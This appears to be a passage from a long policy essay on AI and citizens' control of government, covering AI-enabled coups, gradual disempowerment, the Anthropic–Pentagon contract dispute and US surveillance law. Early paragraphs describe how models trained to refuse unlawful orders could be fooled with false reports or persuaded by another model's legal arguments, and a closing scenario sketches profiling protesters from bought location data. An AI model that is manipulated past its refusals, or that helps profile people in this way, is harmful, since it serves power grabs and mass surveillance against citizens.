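The authors, writing in April 2025, say that all three risk factors require AI far more capable than anything then available. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a forum post from 2026, predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will probably spread to competitors and eventually to open models. It argues that a much smaller group could then cause targeted political disruption, because attackers could strike digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise. Such disruption falls well short of a coup, since a group that can switch off a network can't necessarily govern a country. The worked example with 100 people also requires less capable AI than a coup does. Compiling a list of protesters, matching it to addresses and drafting the paperwork might once have taken a hundred clerks, and a model doesn't have to be superhuman to replace most of them.

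The most serious objection is that correlation can work in citizens' favour. If a developer trains a model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, every copy will refuse, which is better protection than a hundred people who each have a 3% chance of refusing. Proposals for law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them, rely on this. But the protection depends heavily on who controls the training, and a customer that demands a version without refusals is asking the developer to remove it. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems usually know less about their situation than people do and are easier to fool. A commander could feed them false reports or use another model to search for a legal argument that happens to convince them.

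*AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends several safeguards. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider and should not let any one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers should write limits into their contracts with governments, and the paper argues that these would last because a government cannot alter a supplier's terms of service on its own. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon could not rewrite the company's terms, but it could punish the company and buy from its competitors, so a contractual limit holds only if other capable suppliers insist on it too. A commenter on a LessWrong post of the paper suggested that oversight could also be abused, since a cynical leader might install allies to supervise the AI companies in the name of preventing a coup.

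### A state that needs its citizens less

Refusal matters because a government needs people to carry out its orders. It also needs them to produce the wealth it taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence does more to keep states responsive than we tend to notice, because we have never seen a state without it. Elections are the visible means of control, but states have also needed educated workers to compete, taxpayers to fund them and motivated soldiers to defend them. The paper argues that these needs pushed rulers to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and replaced much of the army, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens or taking back their liberties.

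*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, names the same problem after the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often serve their people worse because the government can fund itself from the resource. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. Drago and Laine expect the AI curse to be stronger, because oil runs out and extracting it still takes some workers, while AI keeps improving and could replace workers almost everywhere.

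Their own cases show that the incentive doesn't determine the outcome. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token, overlooks this difference when it lists Oman among resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has a savings fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil.

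Economists dispute the resource curse itself. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* discusses a 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, which it takes to raise the possibility that resource wealth goes with higher growth on average and has no consistent effect on the quality of institutions. The finding on growth matters little to the argument about AI, which concerns political control, but the finding on institutions would weaken it considerably. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* notes studies suggesting that democracies manage resource wealth better than other states, but it also finds that problems of theory and method in much of this literature make it hard to draw conclusions. The oil comparison therefore supports the modest conclusion that a government which needs its people less can neglect them more safely, and that strong institutions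 may prevent it from doing so.

Retired people in every rich democracy also provide a counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them eagerly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could plausibly reply that retired people benefit from elections that the rest of society has the power to defend, but they would then be conceding that economic dependence matters mainly as a way to protect the vote. Drago and Laine themselves conclude that democracy is probably necessary to break the curse.

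They also consider the threat of revolt, which helps explain why most Gulf monarchies, and Oman in particular, built welfare states. They doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long under advanced AI, since a government could detect nearly all major threats early and might use autonomous drones against an uprising. On this point, the dependence argument relies on the arguments about surveillance and refusal. If those are wrong, citizens keep considerable leverage even in a highly automated economy.

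The obvious remedies could make the problem worse. *Position* recommends that governments pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The tax could pay for public services, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, which in theory weakens citizens' control. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe this as shifting the burden, argue that if the state hands out the wealth that AI produces, citizens depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them.

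Of the four arguments, this one has the least to do with the contracts in dispute. The main threat to citizens' economic leverage would come from automation across the whole economy, which a clause forbidding the Pentagon to conduct mass surveillance would not stop. The loss of that leverage also seems distant, at least on the broadest measure, labour's share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. Contracts affect the military part of the argument much more directly, because a government can automate its forces long before it can stop depending on taxpayers.

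### Persuading the public

Elections control a government only if voters form their opinions with some independence from it. Every government tries to influence those opinions, often for good reasons, as when it urges people to get vaccinated. With AI, officials could tailor a message to each person, hold millions of conversations at once and adjust the wording based on what worked. Locke thought the worst breach of trust was for an executive to fix the voters' choice in advance, and a government using AI this way could come close to that without tampering with ballots.

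Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" against new forms of manipulation, such as spam and crude propaganda bots. AI could produce subtler forms faster than people learn to recognise them. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state whose party wins landslides through perfectly calibrated messages, and who eventually faces so little opposition that he can dissolve the legislature. They also mention a more extreme case, in which AI is so persuasive that people hand over power, but they set it aside without judging how likely it is.

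Smaller effects could also weaken citizens' control. In a two-party election, persuading one voter in a hundred to switch sides changes the margin by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable and potential opponents give up, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could help a leader create this impression. Making an election result look inevitable could likewise keep people from voting, even if the government wins no one over.

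In a free country, however, opposition parties, newspapers and campaigners can also use AI to compete with the government, and citizens may discount anything that comes from the state. Drago and Laine suggest that a large number of AI-written ideologies could prevent any one of them from standing out. Experiments can measure how well models persuade individuals in controlled conversations, but the results are a poor guide to an election, where many people are arguing at once.

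This objection is strongest when the government speaks openly. If people know the source of a message, they can weigh its motives, and the opposition can answer. Neither is possible when officials use accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens. Covert persuasion therefore threatens popular sovereignty in a way that a public campaign with the same arguments does not. A government may also know more than its competitors about the people it addresses, especially if it already uses AI to read their records.

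### Officials, law and citizens' own AI

One reply to all these arguments is that officials still give the orders. A minister who uses a model to draw up a list of suspects is as responsible for it as one who used a room full of clerks, and voters can remove either government. But the clerks also saw what was being done and could testify to it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humans could remain nominally in control while the reasoning behind decisions becomes too complex for people to review without the help of more AI. Software could also improve matters, since it can record every instruction, while spoken instructions may leave no record. Davidson and colleagues recommend such logs, but these help citizens only if someone outside the chain of command can read them.

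One objection is that the law still binds the government. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful, and that autonomous weapons, under current conditions, would do so little to spare civilians that their use would probably violate international law. "Any lawful purpose" would then arguably exclude both without a special clause. If this is right, Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented any lawful use of Claude, and it is harder to explain why the Pentagon opposed them so strongly, unless it objected on principle to a supplier setting terms. If the argument is wrong, the law doesn't provide the protection the objection relies on. In practice, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not hear the question for years.

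Citizens will also have AI, which could help them contest a fine, search public records or organise a campaign. Ordinary people now often give up on these things for lack of time or money. Amodei names the balance of power between state and society as one of five policy areas that AI should make governments rethink. *When Power Writes the Rules*, a critique of his essay, lists citizens' access to AI legal counsel among the concerns of his section on state power. His company could profit from selling such counsel, though that doesn't make it a bad idea. But a model can't give a citizen the power to demand records, search a house or make an arrest. Citizens and the government may also have different models. Companies train their public versions to refuse many requests, and a government that obtains a version without those refusals gains an advantage that faster progress for everyone won't remove.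 This is why Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful systems with legislatures, auditors and, where it is safe, the public.

Finally, the forecasts may be wrong. Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, but also cited a 2023 survey of experts whose median estimate ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the milestone was defined. A long delay would greatly weaken the argument about taxes and labour, which assumes that AI can replace most workers, and would postpone the fully automated army. It would matter less to an official who wants to replace 95 of 100 clerks, and hardly at all to an agency that wants to use a model to read records it already has.

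## Theory: the case against limits set by AI companies

The companies that sell frontier models should not necessarily set the limits on government use, even if unrestricted use would weaken citizens' control over the government. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and a company that can deny the state an important tool has considerable power. Pentagon officials, defence contractors and independent writers have objected to company limits on four grounds: the mandate that elections confer, the power of the state, the reliability of suppliers and the threat from foreign rivals.

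### The mandate to decide

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made the mandate argument to reporters in February 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He argued that a company that adds its own rules is making policy that nobody voted for. He also said that the country already had democratically passed surveillance laws and that the department had its own regulations on autonomy.

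Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, applies the same reasoning to a company's choice of customers. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a defence company which applies criteria beyond the law in deciding whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy", with executives in de facto control of foreign policy. Anduril sells to the Pentagon, so Luckey has an interest in agreeing with it.

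His best point is that "autonomous" and "defensive" are hard to define. In a post reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asks whether it is defensive to protect an asset during an offensive operation, or to station a carrier group off the coast of a country that sees it as a threat. No clause can answer such questions in advance, so someone has to interpret it later. A supplier with a say in the interpretation has a say in military policy, even if everyone liked the clause when they signed it. Other companies could also use the precedent for worse purposes. For example, an executive who opposed helping an ally could write that restriction into a contract.

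However, Michael's own account of how rules are made creates a difficulty for him, because Congress has passed no law requiring AI companies to sell their models without limits. The demand for "all lawful uses" came from a Pentagon memo. Scott Alexander argues in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that citizens must obey the state's laws and Constitution, which protect freedom of contract and conscience, but have no further duty to act against their conscience. He thinks that if the Pentagon found a law compelling Anthropic to help, the company should either obey or disobey openly and accept the punishment.

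Luckey has cited President Truman's seizure of the railroads to defend the government's power over companies, according to a hostile account in Gizmodo. But Truman took over the railroads under wartime statutes. When he seized the steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so.

The Pentagon could answer that its contract terms have a democratic basis, because Congress has put the executive in charge of buying weapons and software. This is true, and it is why the department may insist on its terms and buy from anyone who accepts them, but it doesn't oblige any company to accept them.

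Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that Luckey's appeal to a belief in democracy conflates two ideas. People can believe that elected leaders should command the military without committing themselves to do whatever work those leaders ask for (Wiblin 2026). Dwarkesh Patel likewise denies in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that anyone has a duty to help an elected leader violate citizens' rights. On this view, a company that declines to sell to the government is not taking over the government's authority, because the government can still get what it wants elsewhere.

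The fewer alternatives the government has, the harder it is to switch suppliers, and the more a company's refusal resembles a veto. During the months the Pentagon took to replace Claude on its classified networks, Anthropic's terms could constrain the government much as a binding rule would.

The mandate argument also does little to justify punishing a supplier. Dean Ball, whom the Hoover Institution describes as the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract and explained why. He imagines the military asking Google for everyone's search history and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it objects. He sees no difference in principle between that case and Anthropic's.

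Luckey, by contrast, backed the blacklisting and would have gone further, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). But if legislators' decisions are what count, a penalty also needs their authority. Senator Mark Kelly's office says he reminded Michael at a Senate hearing that Congress had chosen to make the statute about sabotage and subversion.

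### Uses that could affect the next election

Officials have a mandate only because voters can withdraw it. If a government used AI to watch opposition parties, journalists and campaigners, it could make itself harder to remove, and its win at the last election would not give it the authority to do that.

Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), by the OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak, notes that mass surveillance in East Germany used one percent of the population as informants, in addition to the full-time secret police. The same share of the US population today would be about 3.4 million people. A government that had to recruit that many people would find it hard to keep the surveillance secret from voters, but one that used software might not.

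The mandate argument therefore fails for any use that would seriously weaken elections. That doesn't make a company the right judge of which uses would. Executives can claim that a policy threatens democracy when they merely dislike it, and the effect of a surveillance programme on an election may be slow and hard to predict. The best argument for letting companies refuse anyway is that a wrongful refusal delays the government while it finds another supplier, whereas wrongful compliance may leave voters less able to correct the mistake. This argument is much weaker on a battlefield, where a wrongful refusal can kill people.

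The argument is therefore stronger against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons than against its limit on domestic surveillance. One of Michael's examples was a drone swarm approaching a military base too fast for a human to react. Elected leaders have a strong claim to decide how to stop it, because that decision has nothto do with elections. But bulk surveillance of the country's own residents can affect the elections that give those leaders their authority. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and largely agrees with Luckey, similarly told the online talk show TBPN that Anthropic's case was compelling on surveillance but significantly weaker on weapons, because a country has a military to make that sort of judgment. The distinction is imperfect, since a government could also use autonomous weapons against its own citizens.

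Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor. The check would be weak, though, because the successor could let the contract lapse and buy from another company, whereas repealing a statute would take a vote in Congress.

### Nuclear weapons and private power

Thompson's own argument is harsher than Luckey's and would apply to any government, elected or not. Writing in March 2026, he argued that international law has force only where someone can enforce it, so relations between states depend on what they can do to one another. Nuclear weapons change what a state can do, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. If a private company had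 developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he wrote, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company.

He granted that current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival an army. But if they are heading that way, he thought, either Anthropic will accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made a similar prediction at a conference that week. Karp said that an industry that takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also lets down the military will be nationalised.

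Readers disagreed about what Thompson was advocating. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) read the article as a case against rule by corporations, and quotes Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, who called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Thompson told TBPN that it was "not a normative article", that he did not endorse what was happening and that he wished he had said so in the text. That is a fair description of what he wrote about the punishment, but the article does take a side on who should decide. He wrote that letting an unelected executive control such powerful capabilities leads to a more despotic future, and that he would rather the US government held that power.

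Wiblin's main objection is that Thompson slips from predicting what a powerful state will do to telling people to accept it. Thompson's argument also concerns only state sovereignty. If force settles who decides, ordinary voters have no better claim than Amodei, since they don't command the army either. Anyone who relies on both this argument and the mandate argument needs a further reason why whoever commands the army should listen to voters.

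Wiblin also doubted that fear of private power explained the Pentagon's behaviour. A government that thought AI companies were building something like nuclear weapons would presumably act against the whole industry, ask Congress for legislation and protect the designs from theft. The Pentagon instead punished one company and offered its competitors looser terms.

He spoke in March, and events since then fit Thompson's prediction better. Tsiporah Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, that a presidential order of 2 June requires AI companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. Ten days later the government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration then asked OpenAI to stagger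 the release of GPT-5.6. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and early government access. These measures were unrelated to Anthropic's two limits on military use, but they extended beyond a single disobedient company.

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that no government would tolerate a veto from the only company able to build nuclear weapons. He thinks the comparison with AI fails because a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation. He argues that Thompson's logic would have let governments requisition any factory during the industrial revolution. Free societies instead banned or regulated specific dangerous products, and Patel would do the same with AI. He adds that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors, so the Pentagon doesn't need to override anyone's property rights to get a capable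 model.

That last reply would no longer hold if one company pulled far ahead. Thompson also gave TBPN a reason to expect the state to keep depending on private companies. The government built the first nuclear weapons itself, but frontier AI requires hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending a year, which companies can recover only by selling to everyone. The government is therefore a small customer. He compared this with Intel's early days, when co-founder Bob Noyce chose to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because he foresaw a much larger commercial market.

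### Depending on a supplier

The Pentagon relied most heavily on the practical concern that software might fail when soldiers needed it. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, traces this concern to the question that Anthropic asked Palantir after the January raid in Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if a guardrail caused a refusal during the next such operation and put troops at risk. When he raised this with Hegseth, the department's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier and that they had no alternative. The D.C. Circuit later accepted that the worry was reasonable.

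Fried puts the general case in three points:

- Terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are imprecise, and deciding what they cover takes legal and political judgment, which democracies assign to legislatures, courts and military authorities.
- If every supplier sets different limits, an operation could comply with one company's policy and break another's, and officers might discover this in the middle of a crisis.
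- Once AI becomes part of the infrastructure of war, the ability to suspend service gives a supplier leverage over the state.

Arguments against company-set limits usually use Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, as their example. Dwarkesh Patel imagines a future Democratic administration negotiating with Musk, who reserves the right to cancel if he decides the military is using Starlink in a war that Congress has not authorised. The condition sounds reasonable and upholds Congress's constitutional role, but Patel thinks no military could let a contractor, especially one it distrusts, shut off something its operations rely on. He says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms for the same reason. His example is a good test for people who sided with Anthropic because they dislike the Trump administration, since it applies a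 company's limits to a Democratic one.

Ball uses Starlink to show that limits on military customers are common. Contracts for communications technology often exclude particular countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But he distinguishes technical limits, such as a jet not being certified above some altitude, from policy limits, such as telling the air force it may not fly there. He thinks the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits and companies probably shouldn't ask for them. He still rejects the claim that terms like Anthropic's violate the norms of defence contracting, because the Biden and Trump administrations both agreed to them.

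These concerns are good reasons to write a better contract or choose another supplier. Alexander argues that the Pentagon shouldn't sign contracts that tie its hands. Ball proposes a procurement rule that would bar contractors on classified work from imposing policy limits or accepting them from subcontractors, and would give existing suppliers a deadline to waive theirs. That rule would have protected the department without declaring anyone a security risk. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's contract did not let it cut off the military suddenly, and the government has since accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. If so, the remaining danger was that the model's training would make it refuse some requests, and the department could test for such refusals before relying on it.

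The demand for "all lawful uses" doesn't remove the vagueness that Fried describes, because someone still has to decide what is lawful. Patel recalls that after 2001, government lawyers interpreted a law allowing the collection of records "relevant" to an investigation as covering every phone record in the country. Under the demand, government lawyers would interpret the limits instead of the supplier. Fried would consider that an improvement, and for decisions in combat she is probably right. It is less clear that she is right about surveillance, because the government's interpretations of surveillance law are often secret.

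Her point about differing limits is strongest when one operation depends on several models at once. Otherwise, the department can send a task to whichever model's terms allow it. Michael said he wanted all the leading companies on identical terms so that one could replace another. Having several suppliers would reduce each one's leverage even if their terms differed.

Governments can also cut off access. Fried reports that when the June directive shut down Anthropic's new models, a French advisory council called it the "kill switch" that people had been warning about. A decision in Washington had suddenly cut European users off from a service they relied on, much as the Pentagon had feared it might be cut off itself.

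### Rivals without such limits

The security argument starts from the speed of modern weapons, which may leave a person no time to approve each shot against a large number of drones or missiles. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the disagreement over autonomous weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system with weapons in space, and that Michael came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle. Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) that China's military is investing heavily in the same capabilities without equivalent ethical constraints.

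This argument can also appeal to popular sovereignty. Protection from attack is one of the main things voters ask of a state, and a country that loses a war may lose control of its government. A company that weakens the country's defences would then work against something the people have chosen.

But it isn't clear that Anthropic's limits did much to weaken them. Rutter himself notes that in December 2025 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for missile and cyber defence. In the February statement that Stratechery reproduces, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making its models reliable enough, but the department had not accepted. If he was right that the models weren't yet reliable enough, the military lost little from the limit, because a weapon that picks the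 wrong targets would do little to counter a rival. This reply doesn't explain why the company should be the judge of reliability, when the military tests its own weapons and knows more about how it would use them.

The security argument applies less to surveillance. China's freedom to watch its own citizens gives it no obvious military advantage over the United States, and Anthropic allowed lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. Supporters of unrestricted use would have to show that bulk analysis of residents' data catches spies or terrorists whom more targeted methods miss.

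Rutter also argues that when one supplier refuses, the government's requirements pass to another, which may have weaker commitments. He gives this as a reason for companies not to withdraw. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But a quick replacement also reduces the harm a refusal does to security, because soldiers go without the tool only until the new one arrives. Senator Kelly raised the concern at the hearing that the ban itself might put service members at risk if Anthropic's product was the best available. A department worried mainly about falling behind China could have kept Claude for the work Anthropic allowed and used another model for the rest.

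### Leaving the decision to legislatures

People on different sides of the dispute often want legislators to settle it. Thompson shares the fear that AI will remove the practical obstacles that have protected people's privacy, and wants Congress to pass new laws and strengthen oversight. Ball, who condemned the Pentagon's conduct, agrees that the proper way to get a new policy is to pass a law. Rutter objects to what legal scholars have called "regulation by contract", in which procurement officers and companies settle the rules of war between themselves. He proposes a standing independent panel of industry representatives, military and intelligence leaders, and a third group drawn from Congress, the law, civil liberties organisations and allied countries. The panel would set the minimum human control over lethal force and the conditions for domestic surveillance. He wants such rules in statutes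 and treaties so that they can't easily be rewritten when the political mood changes.

Unlike a contract, a statute could bind every agency, whichever model it used, including software the government had built itself. That would end the patchwork Fried describes. Legislators would also have to defend it in public, and a later legislature could repeal it if voters changed their minds.

But Congress rarely acts. Ball calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke", and says that people who want a result in less than 15 years look for a way other than legislation. Gruber observes that Congress played no part in the affair, not even in the Pentagon's new name, which only Congress can make official. Thompson told TBPN that he understood this frustration, but that anyone who turns to Amodei because Congress won't act has given up on the democratic process. Ball warns against assuming that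 democratic control and government control are the same.

In *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, Sharon Strover (2026) quotes the political theorist Bonnie Honig, who holds that democratic power can lie in people acting together as well as in institutions. On that view, the choice between Amodei and Hegseth leaves out the public, who could organise to demand rules of their own.

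Dwarkesh Patel worries that a law giving officials power over models that pose an "autonomy risk" or a threat to national security could let an administration ban any model that refuses to help with surveillance. He would rather ban specific destructive uses and restrict what the government may do with AI. Legislators would be deciding in either case, but a law that restrains the state would affect citizens' control very differently from one that gives the state command of the models.

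The two sides draw opposite conclusions from Congress's silence. Michael said, according to DefenseScoop, that guardrails should suit the department's uses "so long as they're lawful", which would allow whatever Congress hasn't forbidden. Amodei told CBS News, in remarks quoted by Pirate Wires, that for now the companies were the ones seeing the technology on the front line. Until Congress legislates, agencies may do what existing law allows, and companies may decline to help them. Like most private decisions, a refusal to sell is legitimate without a democratic mandate. For the same reason, it has no authority over anyone else, and it should give way if Congress passes a constitutional law on the subject.

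### Whether a company's ethics are a safeguard

Critics also question the limits Anthropic chose. Rutter calls them "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He points out that Amodei predicts AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs while his company keeps selling it, and that Anthropic's models supported the bombing of Iran. The point about jobs may count against Amodei's moral authority, but it is irrelevant to whether the two limits are right. A company can also consistently help fight a war and refuse to help watch the population at home. Strover's objection is stronger. Claude is integrated with products from Palantir, a company deeply invested in surveillance, so Anthropic was already closer to surveillance work than its public stand suggested.

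Others think the limits served Anthropic's business. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company leaked the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who oppose Trump. Thompson has made a related charge about Fable, where the issue was not military use. Anthropic's supporters see a safety measure there, but Thompson, as quoted in Reece (2026), sees a hard-nosed decision to cut off would-be competitors. In the Pentagon dispute, however, the company gave up a contract and risked far more, and Alexander takes this as a sign that it meant what it said. The company could have been sincere and still expected to benefit.

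The motive matters less than whether such limits would last. They depend on a few managers, who can change their minds or lose their jobs. The public had no say in which of Anthropic's restrictions survived the negotiations. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah has conceded part of this argument. According to Fried, he said at the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI that developers alone cannot set the ethical boundaries of their systems, because competition and money shape the technology. The encyclical rejects the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern. Fried applies this to companies, but it would also count against a government.

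The Internet Governance Project is more favourable to companies and wants them to have a larger role in governing AI, since they know their own systems best. It still calls controls built into a model crude, because they can't take account of context, and accepts that the Pentagon had a legitimate concern about them. The Project also wants transparency requirements and legal protection from retaliation, because otherwise a more accommodating competitor can undercut any company that resists the government. Legal protection would help only while the government needs those companies. Patel expects that by 2028 the government could do without them for some kinds of surveillance, because a freely available model well behind the frontier would be good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

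## What laws and contracts allow

Until Congress passes new laws, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" permits anything that existing law doesn't prohibit. American law restricts how agencies obtain information much more tightly than how they use information they already hold. Very few American rules were written specifically for autonomous weapons, and the executive branch wrote most of those and can change them without Congress.

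### Phone locations and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home, police normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. In two cases in the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that this protection doesn't cover information people hand over to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, became far more important once people began keeping their letters, photographs and diaries on companies' computers.

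The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators without a warrant had obtained months of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the records belonged to the phone company. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere, and that such records cover everyone, including people who weren't suspects when the records were made.

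In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court extended the exception. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant requiring Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres and logged its position an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the records in *Carpenter*. The government argued that looking at only a short period was not a search, and that users had chosen to give Google the data. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) draws a two-part test from the decision, under which the third-party doctrine no longer applies if the data are highly sensitive and the person did not share them for the company to use.

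### Data that agencies can buy

In both cases the police compelled a company to produce its records. Neither decision settled what happens when an agency buys them instead. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* quotes Justice Elena Kagan as saying in *Chatrie* that police intrude on a protected interest "when they demand the information". The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not companies, and a data broker that sells willingly has received no demand.

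The government has relied on this distinction before. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available location data for intelligence purposes. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) also describes buying from brokers as entirely legal. It quotes Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, who compares the practice to a police officer paying a landlord for access to a tenant's flat. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, says agencies can do whatever they like with purchased data, except for some phone location data, which it says *Carpenter* protects.

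Both accounts are stated with more certainty than the case law supports. The Court protected location records because of what they reveal, which is the same whether an agency demands them or buys them. But it is odd to say that the government violates a person's privacy by buying what any advertiser can buy. Until the Court decides the question, agencies' own lawyers choose between these arguments.

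Statutes leave agencies mostly free to buy personal data from brokers. A 1986 law stops phone and internet providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it generally doesn't cover brokers that collect location data from weather apps and games. In 2024 Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by China and other foreign adversaries, but not to American agencies. That year the director of national intelligence also issued a framework that tells intelligence agencies to apply extra safeguards to sensitive data they buy, but a later director can withdraw it.

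### Foreign intelligence

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a court, which usually sits in secret, to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies and without an individual warrant for each target. When a target writes to an American, the agency gets the American's messages too. Analysts may search the resulting database for a particular American, so CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, is wrong to state that agencies don't analyse these incidentally collected messages. Congress has argued for years about whether analysts should need a warrant for such searches.

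Section 702 expired in June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate had voted 52 to 47 against taking up a House bill to renew it. But existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. In late November Congress was still divided over whether to attach a renewal to a larger bill.

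Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the intelligence work that FISA doesn't, including most collection abroad. Agencies may collect and keep information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The order allows them to collect publicly available information, and under the Pentagon's manual that includes information anyone can buy. No court has to approve these procedures. A president can amend the order unilaterally, perhaps without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed Justice Department advice that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, not broken it.

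### A protest and a million phones

Suppose a federal agency buys a month of location data on a million residents of a city and asks a model to profile everyone who attended a protest.

The government reads the law as allowing the purchase without a warrant, though *Chatrie* gives the residents a better argument against that reading than they had before. Section 702 doesn't apply, because the agency isn't compelling a company to help it collect foreigners' messages. Executive Order 12333 applies if the buyer is an intelligence agency, but not if it is an immigration or police agency outside the intelligence community.

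Ordinary software can then select the phones that were in the square during the protest. Google ran essentially the same search under a warrant in *Chatrie*. Here the agency runs it on its own computers, and no statute requires it to ask a judge before searching records it has bought. Suppose the software finds 5,000 phones.

Brokers usually sell locations under an advertising number instead of a name. But if a phone spends every night at one address, a buyer can easily match it to a resident using address lists, which are also for sale. The agency could get nearly 5,000 names by comparing two datasets, whereas the police in *Chatrie* obtained three in the last stage of their warrant.

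Next, the model reads each person's public posts, political donations and employment history, and writes a profile. At two hours per profile, five analysts would need a year, or 10,000 hours in total, to do this work. A model could do it in an afternoon. None of the laws described so far depends on whether a person or a model does the reading.

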